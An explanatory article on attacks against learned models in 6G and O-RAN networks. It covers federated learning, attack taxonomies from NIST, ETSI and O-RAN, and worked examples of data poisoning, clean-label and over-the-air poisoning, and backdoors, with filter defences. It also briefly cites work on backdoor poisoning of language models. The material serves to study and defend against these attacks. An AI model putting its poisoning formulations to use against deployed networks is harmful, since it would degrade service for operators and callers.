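# Attacks on machine-learning models in distributed and collaborative 6G networks

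## Where 6G networks use learned models and how they train them together

Attacks on machine-learning models in mobile networks are attempts to make a learned component fail or to steal what it has learned. An attacker can corrupt a model's training data, feed a trained model inputs crafted to mislead it, or query it to extract its parameters or training data. These attacks matter for 6G, the planned successor to 5G, because its designers want learned models in radio receivers, in the controllers that manage base stations and in the core network. They also want many devices, sites or companies to train some of those models jointly. No live 6G network exists yet, so researchers test attacks in simulations and on 5G equipment.

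### How far 6G has come by late 2026

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, decides what counts as 6G, which it calls IMT-2030. 3GPP, the partnership of standards organisations behind 3G, 4G and 5G, writes the specifications that phone and base station makers follow.

The ITU's 6G framework, published in December 2023, names six usage scenarios, including "AI and communication". An ITU working party agreed on 20 draft performance requirements in February 2026, and according to ITU's *IMT-2030* (2026), its parent study group is due to consider them for approval on 1 December. Lee's *Building the Foundation for Global 6G Standardization* lists an AI-related requirement among the new ones. A radio technology could still qualify as 6G without meeting it. According to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Oct 2026* (2026), the draft submission rules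 that the working party advanced on 8 October 2026 require a candidate to meet the minimum requirements of either the AI scenario or the "ubiquitous connectivity" scenario.

The 6G work in 3GPP's current cycle, Release 20, consists only of studies (Jain and Chen, *3GPP Release 20*, April 2026). The specifications belong to Release 21, whose requirements work 3GPP approved in March 2026. According to the FirstNet Authority (2026), the US agency for the public-safety network, 3GPP is due to freeze the requirements in March 2027, the architecture in June 2028, the protocols in December 2028 and the machine-readable message formats in March 2029. Ericsson's *6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions* (2026) gives 2030 as the expected year of the first commercial systems. Global Times' *6G declaration in Shanghai calls for unified global standards* (2026) gives a similar date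 for China, where a second round of trials has reached system testing with prototype base stations.

Where AI will sit in the 6G architecture is still undecided. According to GSMA's *6G Progress Report* (2026), 3GPP's architecture study has 24 key issues. In August 2026 the responsible group narrowed the proposals for the core network to three rival designs. According to an analysis by the consultancy Omdia in Báo Mới's *Tiêu chuẩn 6G toàn cầu trước nguy cơ chia rẽ*, the designs differ most on where to place AI, for instance in its own domain or inside dedicated network elements. For now, any map of the models in a 6G core is therefore an extrapolation from 5G.

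### One connection and the models it meets

If 6G networks are built the way their designers hope, a video call from a railway platform will depend on several learned models. A learned model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer has set by working through examples. *Inference* is the use of the finished model on new inputs.

The phone's signal reaches the base station as a grid of complex numbers, one for each narrow frequency and each short time slot, distorted by reflections and noise. A conventional receiver estimates the distortion, undoes it and reads off the bits in separate stages. A neural receiver does most of that work in one model. Its input is the grid. Its output is a score for every transmitted bit, the log-likelihood ratio

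$$\log\frac{P(\text{bit}=1)}{P(\text{bit}=0)},$$

whose sign gives the guess and whose size gives the confidence. An error-correcting decoder then works on the scores. It can repair a good many hesitant mistakes, but confident wrong scores pull it off course, the block fails and the phone has to send it again. The caller sees frozen video or, if this goes on, loses the connection.

To transmit to a phone, the base station has to know where to aim its beam. It relies on channel state information (CSI), an estimate of how the radio channel changes a signal, which in many bands only the phone can measure. With dozens of antennas, the full estimate is too large to report several times a second. In learned CSI compression, an encoder model in the phone turns the estimate into a short string of bits, and a decoder model in the base station uses the string to reconstruct an approximate estimate.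 If the reconstruction is wrong, the beam misses the phone, which weakens its signal and may cause interference for someone else. The encoder and decoder must be compatible even though different companies make the phone and the base station, so the companies must cooperate on training in some form before the feature can work.

Some decisions are made above the level of a single radio link. An Open RAN (O-RAN) is a radio access network with open interfaces between parts from different makers. Its RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC) hosts applications that tune the base stations. The fast applications, called xApps, act within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. An xApp can detect interference from a picture of the spectrum or from measurements such as signal quality and error rate. If it detects interference, the controller can switch the call to a slower but more robust form of transmission. A missed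 detection leaves the call on a fast setting that keeps failing, while a false alarm slows the call unnecessarily.

The slower applications, rApps, run in the operator's management platform. One common design saves power by switching cells off. It uses the recent and expected load of each cell to choose which ones to put to sleep. If it turns off too many, callers may lose coverage or be moved to a crowded neighbouring cell. If it turns off too few, it only wastes electricity. These errors may matter more in 6G, because 3GPP is studying longer gaps between the signals that a base station has to broadcast. Ericsson argues that longer gaps would let the base station shut down parts of its radio equipment when cells are empty.

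The "expected load" comes from another model. A traffic prediction model takes past measurements, such as the data volume in each cell for every 15 minutes over several weeks, and forecasts the next few hours. A wrong forecast leads the operator to provide too little or too much capacity. It harms calls only indirectly, through the rApps or planners that rely on it.

The Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF), deeper in the network, is the part of the 5G core that 3GPP specified for analytics. It collects reports from other core functions and the management system, and produces statistics and predictions, such as the load on a network slice (a virtual network reserved for one class of service) or warnings about unusual device behavior. Other functions subscribe to these results and act on them, so errors can lead them to route the video call through an overloaded server or restrict a harmless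 phone.

These models also affect one another's training data over time. *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks* (Perin, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed loop in which model outputs support network decisions, those decisions change the state of the network, and the changed network produces the next training data. For example, a sleeping cell records no traffic. If the operator trains next month's forecast on this month's records without correcting for this, the lack of traffic caused by the switch-off will count as a lack of demand.

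### Training, and why it spreads out

Training starts from a *loss*, a single number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on a set of examples. For a traffic forecast it might be the average squared gap between predicted and actual load. The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Training moves every parameter a small step against its slope and repeats, many thousands of times:

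$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla F(w).$$

Here $w$ denotes all the parameters, $F$ the loss, $\nabla F$ its gradient and $\eta$ the step size. Inference uses the resulting $w$ without changing it.

The simplest arrangement is to collect all the training examples in one data centre and train the model there. Perin and colleagues give three reasons why this suits 6G badly. First, continuously moving measurements from every radio site and device uses bandwidth and energy. Second, the round trip to the centre can take longer than the decision allows, in which case an attack detector, for example, is useful only for forensics. Third, the data belong to operators, vendors and business customers who have legal or commercial reasons to keep them on their own systems. The third problem seems the hardest to solve through engineering, since a faster link doesn't help two operators who aren't allowed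 to show each other their records.

### One round of federated averaging

Federated learning addresses that problem by moving models instead of data. *Clients* train on their own data, and a *server* combines their results. In the standard method, federated averaging, round $t$ goes as follows.

1. The server picks a set of clients $S_t$ and sends them the current global model $w^t$.
2. Each client $k$ starts from $w^t$ and takes a number of gradient steps on its own examples, ending with its own version, $w_k^{t+1}$.
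3. The client sends that version back, or only the difference $w_k^{t+1}-w^t$ (its *model update*), along with the number of examples it used, $n_k$.
4. The server averages the versions, giving each client weight in proportion to its data:

$$w^{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k^{t+1},\qquad n=\sum_{k\in S_t} n_k .$$

The result is the new global model, and the next round begins. For example, if three radio sites with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 examples return values of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2 for one parameter, its new value is $0.6\times0.5+0.3\times0.7+0.1\times1.2=0.63$. An unweighted average would be 0.8. In the basic method, the server has no way to check the returned parameters or the reported number of examples, $n_k$.

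The averaging works best when every client's data look like a random sample from the same pool. In a mobile network they do not. A city-centre cell is busy at noon and full of short sessions, while a rural one has a few users, an evening peak and different radio reflections. The literature calls such data non-identical, or non-IID, and the trouble they cause is easy to see with one parameter. Let two sites hold equal amounts of data, with losses

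$$F_A(w)=\tfrac12 w^2,\qquad F_B(w)=\tfrac92 (w-10)^2 .$$

Site A's loss is lowest at $w=0$ and site B's at $w=10$. Their average loss is lowest at $w=9$, because the same error raises B's loss more. If each site trains to its own optimum before it reports, the server averages 0 and 10 and gets 5, where the average loss is 62.5, compared with 22.5 at $w=9$. Further rounds don't change the result, because both sites start from 5 and train to 0 and 10 again. If each site instead takes a single small gradient step per round, the global model approaches 9, but the clients have to communicate far more often.

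Honest clients with unusual data send unusual updates, so a server cannot assume that every outlier is malicious. Perin and colleagues note that poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data or updates, is especially hard to detect when data come from many sources of uneven quality.

### Few organisations or many devices

The same formula applies to two quite different settings, *cross-silo* and *cross-device* training. In cross-silo training, the clients are organisations, such as three operators that jointly train a fraud detector. They know each other, have contracts and large datasets, and can all take part in every round. In cross-device training, the clients are thousands or millions of phones or sensors, each with little data and an unreliable connection. The server receives updates from only a small sample of them in each round and may never sample the same phone twice. To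 join a cross-silo group, an attacker has to compromise an organisation or be one, and then holds a large share of the average. A single phone is much easier to obtain but carries almost no weight, so the attacker needs many phones or a way to exaggerate their updates.

In *horizontal* federated learning, the usual form, every client has the same types of measurement about different users or cells. In *vertical* federated learning, the clients hold different information about the same users. For example, an operator knows a subscriber's radio conditions, and a video service knows how often their video froze.

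Three further arrangements depart from the exchange of whole models with a server.

*Split learning* divides a neural network between a device and a server. The device computes the first layers on its own data and sends the intermediate values to the server, which computes the rest. During training, the server adjusts its own layers and returns the gradient at the cut, which the device uses to adjust its layers.

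*Peer-to-peer training* has no server, so no single party can inspect all the updates. Each node takes gradient steps to reach an intermediate model $z_k$, then mixes it with its neighbours' models. In Perin and colleagues' formulation, the node's next model is $(1-\rho)z_k+\rho\,A_k$, where $A_k$ is a combination of the neighbours' models and $\rho$ is the weight given to $A_k$.

In *over-the-air aggregation*, clients transmit their updates simultaneously on the same frequencies, encoding the numbers in signal strength. The radio waves add together, so the server gets the sum of the updates, plus noise, in a single transmission and never receives an individual update.

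### What exists today

Live 4G and 5G networks already use traffic forecasting and automatic cell sleep, some of it with learned models and some with simple rules. The NWDAF has been in 3GPP's specifications since the first 5G release. Release 18 added a procedure for several NWDAFs to train a model by horizontal federated learning, with authorisation for those that join, and Release 19 added the vertical form. Cross-silo training inside the core is therefore the only kind of federated learning discussed here that has a firm place in the mobile standards. Both procedures are optional, however, and an operator can run a 5G core without turning them on.

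The O-RAN Alliance, the industry group behind Open RAN, has specified the controller, its interfaces and the division into xApps and rApps for 5G. It began technical work on 6G in February 2026. Ericsson describes the plan as an evolution of the 5G design, to arrive at most three to six months behind 3GPP. Attacks on today's xApps and rApps therefore have a fair chance of working in 6G networks too.

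Learned models for the radio link are less developed. 3GPP is writing support for AI on the radio interface, including CSI compression, in the 5G-Advanced half of Release 20. That work was 20 per cent complete in December 2025, according to Điện tử Ứng dụng's *3GPP hoàn tất Release 19, khởi động nghiên cứu 6G*, and Jain and Chen give March 2027 as the date of the protocol freeze. Neural receivers exist as prototypes. They need no standard of their own as long as the transmitted signal stays the same, because 3GPP leaves the internal design of receivers to manufacturers. The signal will stay much the same in 6G, since by June 2026 3GPP had settled on the 5G family of waveforms and on reusing most of 5G's error-correcting codes. Experiments on 5G-style signals are therefore better evidence about 6G receivers than experiments on the 5G core are about the 6G core, whose design is still in dispute.

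Cross-device training works outside telecoms, for example in phone keyboards, but it is still a research proposal for training the radio network's own models, as are split learning, peer-to-peer training and over-the-air aggregation. Perin and colleagues call decentralisation "a fundamental architectural requirement" for 6G intelligence. This is a European research project's position, and 3GPP has not adopted such a requirement.

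## The kinds of attack and how to tell them apart

An operator whose interference detector starts to fail has to work out whether an attack is the cause and, if so, what kind, because different attacks need very different remedies. Cleaning the training records won't stop a transmitter from misleading the finished model, nor will retraining help if a rival has copied it. The operator can classify most attacks by asking when the attacker acts, what they can access, what they know about the model and what they want.

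### Time, access, knowledge and aim

An attacker can act during training or during use, and the way the model recovers shows which happened. An attack during training corrupts the model's parameters, which stay faulty until someone retrains the model or restores an older version. If the attacker only feeds misleading inputs to a model in use, its parameters don't change, so it works properly again once those inputs stop.

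An attacker may have access to training examples, the updates in federated learning, live inputs, outputs or the file that holds the finished model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, also separates control over a training example from control over its label. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker chooses the example and someone else labels it. For example, someone with a transmitter near a base station can shape what the station records, but the operator decides whether to label the recording "interference" or "clean" in the training set.

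Attacks range from white-box to black-box, depending on how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. White-box experiments measure the worst case, so they are good for testing defences but a poor guide to what an outsider could do. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only ordinary interfaces. That is true of a cloud service that answers queries from any customer, but an xApp has no such public interface. An outsider would have to transmit a signal and infer the xApp's decision from what the base station did next. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. At one decision every 10 milliseconds to 1 second,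 1,000 queries would take between 10 seconds and 17 minutes if the attacker could observe every decision, which is doubtful.

An attacker may want to make a model fail in general, cause a chosen error, or obtain information. If the model is an interference detector, a general failure makes its verdicts useless to everyone, while a chosen error might be overlooking one particular jammer. The information might be a copy of the model, or the fact that a certain site's records were in the training data. The first two aims can overlap, since overlooking a single jammer can leave all the callers in that cell without usable service. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), from the European telecoms standards body ETSI, puts violations of integrity (wrong results) and availability (no usable service) under one heading. An attacker may also aim to cause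 delay, because some inputs make a model compute for so long that its answer arrives too late to use.

The main attacks compare as follows.

| Attack | When | What the attacker touches | Knowledge needed | Usual aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training | Examples, labels or both | Little for crude attacks such as flipped labels | General failure or a chosen error |
| Model poisoning | Training | The update that a client sends | The current global model, which every client receives | General failure or a chosen error |
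| Backdoor | Training and use | Training data, an update or the model file, then a live input | The trigger | A chosen error |
| Adversarial input | Use | Live inputs | Anything from white-box to black-box | A chosen error or general failure |
| Model extraction | Use | Queries and outputs | Black-box is enough | Information about the model |
| Privacy attack on training data | Use; also training, in federated learning | Outputs or updates | Black-box or white-box | Information about the data |

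An attack can fit more than one row. Data poisoning is one way to create a backdoor. An attacker might add a faint tone to some recordings of interference and label them "clean". The trained detector then works normally until a jammer transmits the same tone. Attackers can also combine methods, for example by extracting a model and then using the copy to design adversarial inputs with close to white-box knowledge.

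Privacy attacks have two entries under "when" because a server in federated learning can inspect clients' updates while the model is still being trained. Vassilev and colleagues discuss privacy only for deployed models, so their taxonomy needs a training-time entry to cover jointly trained models.

### Three catalogues and their vocabularies

Standards bodies use different names for the same attacks. Vassilev and colleagues published NIST's current edition in March 2025. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) covers AI systems in general, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) covers Open RAN.

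| What the attacker does | Vassilev and colleagues | ETSI | O-RAN ALLIANCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes training examples or labels | Data poisoning | Data set poisoning | Data manipulation for model skewing |
| Sends a crafted update in federated learning | Model poisoning | Algorithm poisoning | Model control, under model poisoning |
| Alters or replaces a trained model's file | Model poisoning | Model poisoning | Model parameter poisoning |
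| Plants a backdoor | A kind of poisoning | A category of its own | Entries under three headings |
| Alters a live input | Evasion | Input attack or evasion | Evasion |
| Alters the model's output | No category | No category | Output integrity attack |
| Copies a model through queries | Model extraction | Reverse engineering | Model stealing |

ETSI classifies backdoors separately from poisoning because a backdoor requires a second action during use. That choice matters little, but the disagreement over what "model poisoning" means can lead an operator to the wrong defence. ETSI uses the term for an attacker replacing the deployed model with another, much as in a conventional attack on files. A digital signature on the file would expose the replacement. Research on federated learning mostly uses the term for a crafted update, which the server averages into the global model. A signature doesn't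 help against this attack because the operator signs the resulting model as genuine.

The O-RAN ALLIANCE also classifies each threat by STRIDE, a general security scheme whose six types are spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The scheme is coarse for machine learning, because poisoned training data, an altered parameter file and a misleading live input all count as tampering. The catalogue's AI entries also overlap, so their number is a poor guide to how many distinct attacks exist. NIST's taxonomy uses "energy-latency attack" for an attack that makes a model run slowly or use more power, while the O-RAN catalogue uses the same heading for one in which the attacker only watches power use and timing to work out the model's structure.

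Readers also have to check which edition of the O-RAN threat model a paper cites. In June 2025 ETSI republished an older edition as *Publicly Available Specification (PAS); O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), which covers machine-learning threats in about one page, compared with about nine in the O-RAN ALLIANCE's own 2025 edition. The term "inference attack" is best avoided because "inference" is used in two senses. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024) uses the term for evasion, model stealing and data extraction, apparently because all three happen while the model is in use. In "membership inference", "inference" means the attacker's conclusion about the training data.

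### Jamming, faults and false measurements

The O-RAN ALLIANCE defines a radio jammer as a transmitter on the receiver's frequency with enough power to override any signal there. A jammer works just as well against a receiver with no learned parts. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term "adversarial machine learning" for attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learned systems, so plain jamming falls outside it even if the victim is a neural receiver. An experimenter can tell the two apart by replacing the attacker's signal with random noise of the same power. The attack is jamming if the noise does as much harm, and any additional harm from the crafted signal measures the model's own weakness.

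Even an unsophisticated attacker can carry out an adversarial attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimisation. By the same standard, someone who finds by trial and error that an interference detector misses short bursts but catches steady noise of the same power is exploiting the model.

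Faults are harder to separate from attacks because the difference is intent, which the data does not show. For example, a corroded connector might make a radio unit report signal quality 6 decibels too low, and an attacker who controls a healthy unit can report exactly the same numbers. A detector that uses only those numbers cannot distinguish the two cases. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures without an adversary from their taxonomy, whereas ETSI writes that data can become "poisoned" by accident, through careless collection. Work on distributed systems covers both cases with the term *Byzantine client*, meaning a client that may send anything, whether through malice or a fault.

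In both cases, the operator can start by leaving out the suspect data. It then needs to replace a connector in one case and revoke someone's credentials in the other. To tell which case it faces, the operator needs evidence from elsewhere, such as maintenance records, neighbouring sensors and logs of who changed what. Those logs may not be usable. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's list of threats includes logs that lack exact times or system identifiers, and logs in formats too inconsistent to compare.

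Papers on O-RAN often call it "poisoning" when an attacker falsifies the live measurements that an xApp reads. Training is over by then, so these are adversarial inputs, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE classes tampering with inputs during inference as evasion. The looser usage probably arose because measurements from base stations and xApps go into a database in the controller, which false entries contaminate. These entries don't change the model's parameters, so cleaning the training set is useless against them. An effective defence is to check who may write to the database.

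The categories do overlap when the operator stores live measurements and retrains on them. Take a deliberately crude detector with one learned parameter, an alarm threshold equal to three times the average error rate in last month's interference-free records. The normal error rate is 2 per cent, so the alarm sounds above 6 per cent. An attacker's interference raises the true rate to 10 per cent for half the month, and the attacker falsifies those reports to read 5.5 per cent. Each false report is at first an adversarial input, because it makes the detector miss real interference. The system then files it as interference-free, and it becomes poisoned training data. The new average is

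$$\tfrac12\times 2\% + \tfrac12\times 5.5\% = 3.75\%,$$

which puts the new threshold at 11.25 per cent. From now on the attacker can stop falsifying anything, since honest reports of 10 per cent no longer trigger the alarm.

Vassilev and colleagues describe the same pattern in attack detectors for industrial plants, which operators often retrain on recent data to keep up with gradual changes in the equipment. They also cite campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, in which attackers sent millions of emails to try to change what the filter learned. The O-RAN ALLIANCE lists "feedback manipulation" as a separate threat.

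The damage a stored input does depends heavily on its label. The crude detector in effect labels its own training data, so each time it misses interference, it learns from a wrong label. If an engineer later recognises the interval as interference and corrects the label, the same record helps the model. Training on misleading inputs with correct labels is a standard defence called *adversarial training*.

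### One xApp from data collection to retirement

The O-RAN ALLIANCE lists six types of attacker, from script kiddies to nation states, but it is hard to tell from an attacker's type what access they have. The nine-stage life cycle in ETSI's problem statement, from data acquisition to updates, is a better guide to who could tamper with an xApp that detects interference.

During data collection, anyone with a transmitter near the base station can influence the recordings without an account on the network. The maker of the base-station software, or someone who has broken into that software, can change the measurements directly. Whoever then labels the recordings, perhaps a contractor, can introduce errors without being near a radio.

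The developer writes the code and may build on open-source libraries or a pre-trained model, whose suppliers can plant a flaw without seeing the operator's data. ETSI identifies only generic software problems at the design and build stages, while the O-RAN ALLIANCE lists third-party libraries, altered learning code and tampered processors among the threats to AI systems. The O-RAN list seems more useful to an operator here, because a small change to the learning code can produce a faulty model from sound data.

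ETSI considers training the most critical stage. Whoever runs the training computers can potentially read and alter the data, code and parameters. If several operators train the detector jointly, each receives the current model and can send back a crafted update. Testing may not reveal the damage, because developers commonly test on a held-back portion of the training set. If an attacker corrupted the data before the split, that portion contains the same false labels, and a model that has learned them scores well.

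When a model is installed, an employee or intruder with write access to its storage can replace the parameter file, and one with read access gains white-box knowledge of the model. A badly protected maintenance interface can give an outsider similar access.

Once the xApp is running, the owner of the nearby transmitter can send misleading signals. A malicious second xApp with write access to the controller's database can falsify inputs more precisely and needs no radio equipment. An intruder on the link to the base station can change the instruction that results from the model's output without attacking the model itself. Recipients of the outputs may be able to copy the model. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's Y1 interface lets the controller supply network analytics to consumers inside or outside the operator's trusted domain. A consumer who received the detector's outputs this way would still need the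 matching inputs to train a copy.

Each update gives the suppliers, labellers and training hosts another chance to attack the model, and turns stored live data into training data. ETSI's life cycle stops there, but the xApp's files can remain afterwards. Someone who finds the old model on a discarded disk can study it without querying the network. This may help them attack its successor, because adversarial inputs designed for one model can work on another that does the same task. The disk may also hold training records from identifiable sites. According to arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, a summary on a software-architecture site, the standard covers the secure deletion of data and configurations.

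## Poisoned training data

Data poisoning is simplest to analyse when one party does all the training. Suppose an operator trains a model on records from its own network, and an attacker cannot access the training code or the finished model. The attacker can still insert bad records into the data before the operator trains on it.

### The attacker's problem contains the trainer's

The operator wants the parameters with the lowest loss on the training set, whatever that set contains. The attacker wants that same procedure to end badly. Let $D$ be the honest records, $P$ the attacker's records, $F$ the loss and $G$ the attacker's gain. The attacker then faces the problem

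$$\max_{P}\;G(\hat w)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_{w}F(w;\,D\cup P).$$

The right-hand part is the operator's training run, which turns the mixture of records into parameters $\hat w$. The attacker can influence $\hat w$ only by choosing $P$, within limits such as the number of records they control or how far they can alter each one. The gain might be a forecast's average error, or the number of transmissions that a detector misses. This is a *bi-level* problem, because one optimisation is nested inside another.

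A very small detector is enough to show both levels. It judges from the received power whether a radio channel is busy. The unit is dBm, a logarithmic scale on which 10 more means ten times the power. To train it, the operator averages the power of the "idle" recordings, does the same for the "busy" ones, and sets the threshold midway. (An average is the value that minimises squared error, so this counts as loss minimisation with two parameters.) Honest idle samples average -100 dBm and busy ones -80, which puts the threshold at -90. Now the attacker replaces a quarter of the idle set with samples at -80. The idle average becomes

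$$0.75\times(-100)+0.25\times(-80)=-95,$$

and the threshold moves to -87.5. The detector now misses every transmission between -90 and -87.5 dBm.

If the attacker controls a share $q$ of the idle set and puts those samples at $v$ dBm, the threshold is $-90+q(v+100)/2$. The attacker can therefore make up for a small share with extreme values. With 1 per cent of the set, however, the same 2.5 dB shift would require samples at 400 dBm, a power that no radio could receive. Even a crude plausibility check would reject such samples, so the attacker would have to control more records.

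No such formula exists for a neural network, and retraining the victim's model for every candidate $P$ would take far too long. Zheng and Li (2022), in *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, used a shortcut against models that forecast mobile traffic. Their attacker controls a base station and trains two stand-in models on its records. A stand-in takes one training step on the altered records, and the attacker measures its error on the unaltered ones. The gradient of that error shows which way to move each false value to increase the error. The attacker moves the values, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Because one station's records are only a small part of the final training set, the method hides a random 80 per cent of the alterations at each step, so that the stand-in, like the real model, learns mostly from unaltered data.

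### Wrong labels, correct labels and triggers

An attacker could poison the threshold detector by *label flipping*, which here means marking real recordings of transmissions as "idle". An engineer who rechecks some of the labels has a good chance of finding the attack.

Rechecking labels doesn't help against clean-label attacks, which *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) defines as attacks whose poisoned data would pass a human inspection of the labels. An attacker could produce the same false threshold by placing a strong transmitter near the sensor while the operator collects data. If a quarter of the busy samples are that transmitter's signals at -60 dBm, the busy average rises from -80 to -75 dBm, and the midpoint is again -87.5 dBm. Every label is correct because the channel was busy. In traffic forecasting, the label is simply the next measurement,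 so a base station that reports false measurements supplies both the input and its label, and nobody can verify either by looking at it.

For a *backdoor*, the attacker picks a trigger $t$ and a function $g$ that adds it to an input. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), which deals with language models, writes the poisoned set as

$$P=\{(g(x_j,t),\,y_j^*)\},$$

where $y_j^*$ is the response that the attacker wants. The gain now has two parts, because the model should give that response when the trigger is present and behave normally when it is absent. The threshold detector is too simple to hold a backdoor. It compares one number with another, so it can't make an exception for a signal with some additional feature. A neural network has plenty of room for exceptions.

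### False history in a traffic forecast

Zheng and Li tested their attack on Telecom Italia's records of text messages, calls and internet use in Milan and Trentino. They picked 100 cells in each area, treated each cell as a base station and made 20 of them malicious. A malicious station could change its values by up to 20 per cent of its own traffic range. It had no information about the other stations' data and did not coordinate with them. The operator pooled the data from all the stations, trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, and tested it on the last seven days of data.

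The poisoned records raised the mean squared error by 66 to 240 per cent, depending on the area and the type of traffic, and by 28 to 198 per cent for a second type of network. Random changes of the same size did less damage than the optimised ones. Knowing the operator's model mattered less than optimising the changes. When the attackers crafted their data on one type of network and the operator trained the other, the error in Milan still rose by at least 69 per cent.

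Twenty stations out of 100 is a lot for an outsider to compromise. Someone who breaks into a single site controls about 1 per cent of such a training set, though a supplier whose software runs at every site could alter all of it. The paper reports far larger errors for federated learning, where malicious clients send crafted updates. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (2024) adds fake base stations to that setting.

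A larger forecast error does not always hurt users, but it can if it leads the operator to provide too little capacity. Suppose an operator has six carriers (blocks of spectrum) that each handle 100 Mbit/s, and switches on enough to cover the forecast plus 20 per cent. On an evening when users will want 450 Mbit/s, a good forecast of 440 becomes 528 with the margin, so the operator switches on all six. A poisoned forecast of 310 becomes 372, so the operator switches on only four. Users then get at most 400 Mbit/s and some videos stall, while two working carriers stay off. The evening's records will show only 400 Mbit/s, which hides part of the evidence that the forecast was too low.

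The margin absorbs smaller errors, since any forecast above 333 would have turned on at least five carriers, which is enough. Zheng and Li's attack also raises the overall error without aiming for forecasts that are too low, and a forecast that is too high only wastes electricity. Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Breaking Boundaries* that poisoned forecasts could degrade a network or even make it fail, but they too report only forecast errors. An outage is plausible, but neither paper demonstrates one.

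### Filters and real changes in traffic

The obvious defence is to delete suspicious records before training. Zheng and Li tested two filters. The first is a conventional filter that deletes the samples farthest from the average sample. The second, which they designed, adds up the jumps between neighbouring values in each sample and deletes the samples with the largest totals, on the assumption that real traffic rarely changes much from one measurement to the next. The mean squared errors for the recurrent network were as follows.

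| Traffic | No attack | Poisoned, no filter | Poisoned, distance filter | Poisoned, jump filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, texts | 0.317 | 0.580 | 0.643 | 0.339 |
| Milan, calls | 0.065 | 0.162 | 0.168 | 0.090 |
| Milan, internet | 0.108 | 0.368 | 0.239 | 0.137 |
| Trentino, texts | 2.008 | 3.596 | 6.187 | 2.432 |
| Trentino, calls | 0.672 | 1.140 | 2.618 | 1.537 |
| Trentino, internet | 3.845 | 6.402 | 8.812 | 3.107 |

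The distance filter made the forecasts worse in five of six cases, because poisoned samples were about as far from the average as unpoisoned ones and the filter removed many of both. The jump filter undid most of the damage in Milan. In Trentino, it made the call forecasts worse than the attack alone had, but it reduced the internet forecast error to below its level without any attack. Zheng and Li suspect that the unpoisoned internet records there already contained outliers.

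The jump filter deletes a fixed share of the data. The study sets this equal to the share of malicious stations, which a real operator wouldn't know. If the operator guesses 20 per cent and there is no attack, the filter deletes a fifth of the honest records, starting with those that contain real jumps. It can't distinguish poisoned data from the surge in traffic when a concert ends and thousands of people use their phones. A model trained without such surges will forecast normal traffic the next time one occurs.

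Lasting changes cause the same problem. In the threshold example, a new factory might raise the background noise from -100 to -88 dBm. A filter that removes "idle" samples above the old threshold would therefore discard every honest record of the new noise, and the detector would keep reporting an empty channel as busy.

Poisoned data can also be smooth. If a station adds the same amount to every value in a sample, the jumps between values stay the same, and so does the filter's score. Zheng and Li did not test attacks designed to evade their filter, so it's unclear how much harm such changes could do.

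Ilbert and colleagues repair altered traffic histories instead of deleting them. A classifier identifies the altered histories, a denoiser removes the alterations, and a third model then makes the forecast. On altered data, the error was up to 2.51 times lower than with the methods they compared it with. On unaltered data, the system kept up to 92 per cent of the original forecaster's performance. The experiment is closer to a test of manipulated inputs than of poisoning, as they call it, because they computed the alterations against a forecaster with fixed parameters. The classifier also learned from examples of only one attack method and may miss others.

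### Training data corrupted over the air

An attacker with a transmitter can poison training data without breaking into any computer. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (2019) simulates a radio that shares a channel with another user. At the start of each time slot, the radio listens briefly, then transmits if a neural network classifies the channel as idle based on the ten latest power readings. The attacker listens for the receiver's acknowledgements, trains its own neural network to predict which slots will have a successful transmission, and sends a signal during the listening period of those slots.

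If the radio is collecting retraining data at the time, it records high power in slots that the other user left free. If the labels still match the other user's real activity, as they did in the original training set, this is clean-label poisoning. The retrained network should learn that a strong signal can mean an idle channel.

The results fit that explanation. In a test of 500 slots with the attacker silent again, the retrained network mistook 69 busy slots for idle ones. The radio transmitted in 31.6 per cent of slots, up from 19.6, and the share of its transmissions that succeeded fell from 97 to 61 per cent. Throughput, defined in the paper as successful transmissions per idle slot, fell only from 99 to 87 per cent. The 87 per cent includes eight transmissions that succeeded in busy slots, and without them it would be 80. The other user may lose more than the radio does, since the radio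 now transmits over their signals.

The same interference does far more immediate damage to a model in use, where it cut throughput to 3 per cent. That result first appeared in Shi, Erpek and colleagues' *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning* (2019), which has "poisoning" in its title although the attack changes no training data. The attacker has to keep transmitting to hold throughput that low, whereas a poisoned network keeps making mistakes after the attacker stops. All these numbers come from one simulated layout with roughly 100 idle slots per test, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

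### A backdoor in a signal classifier

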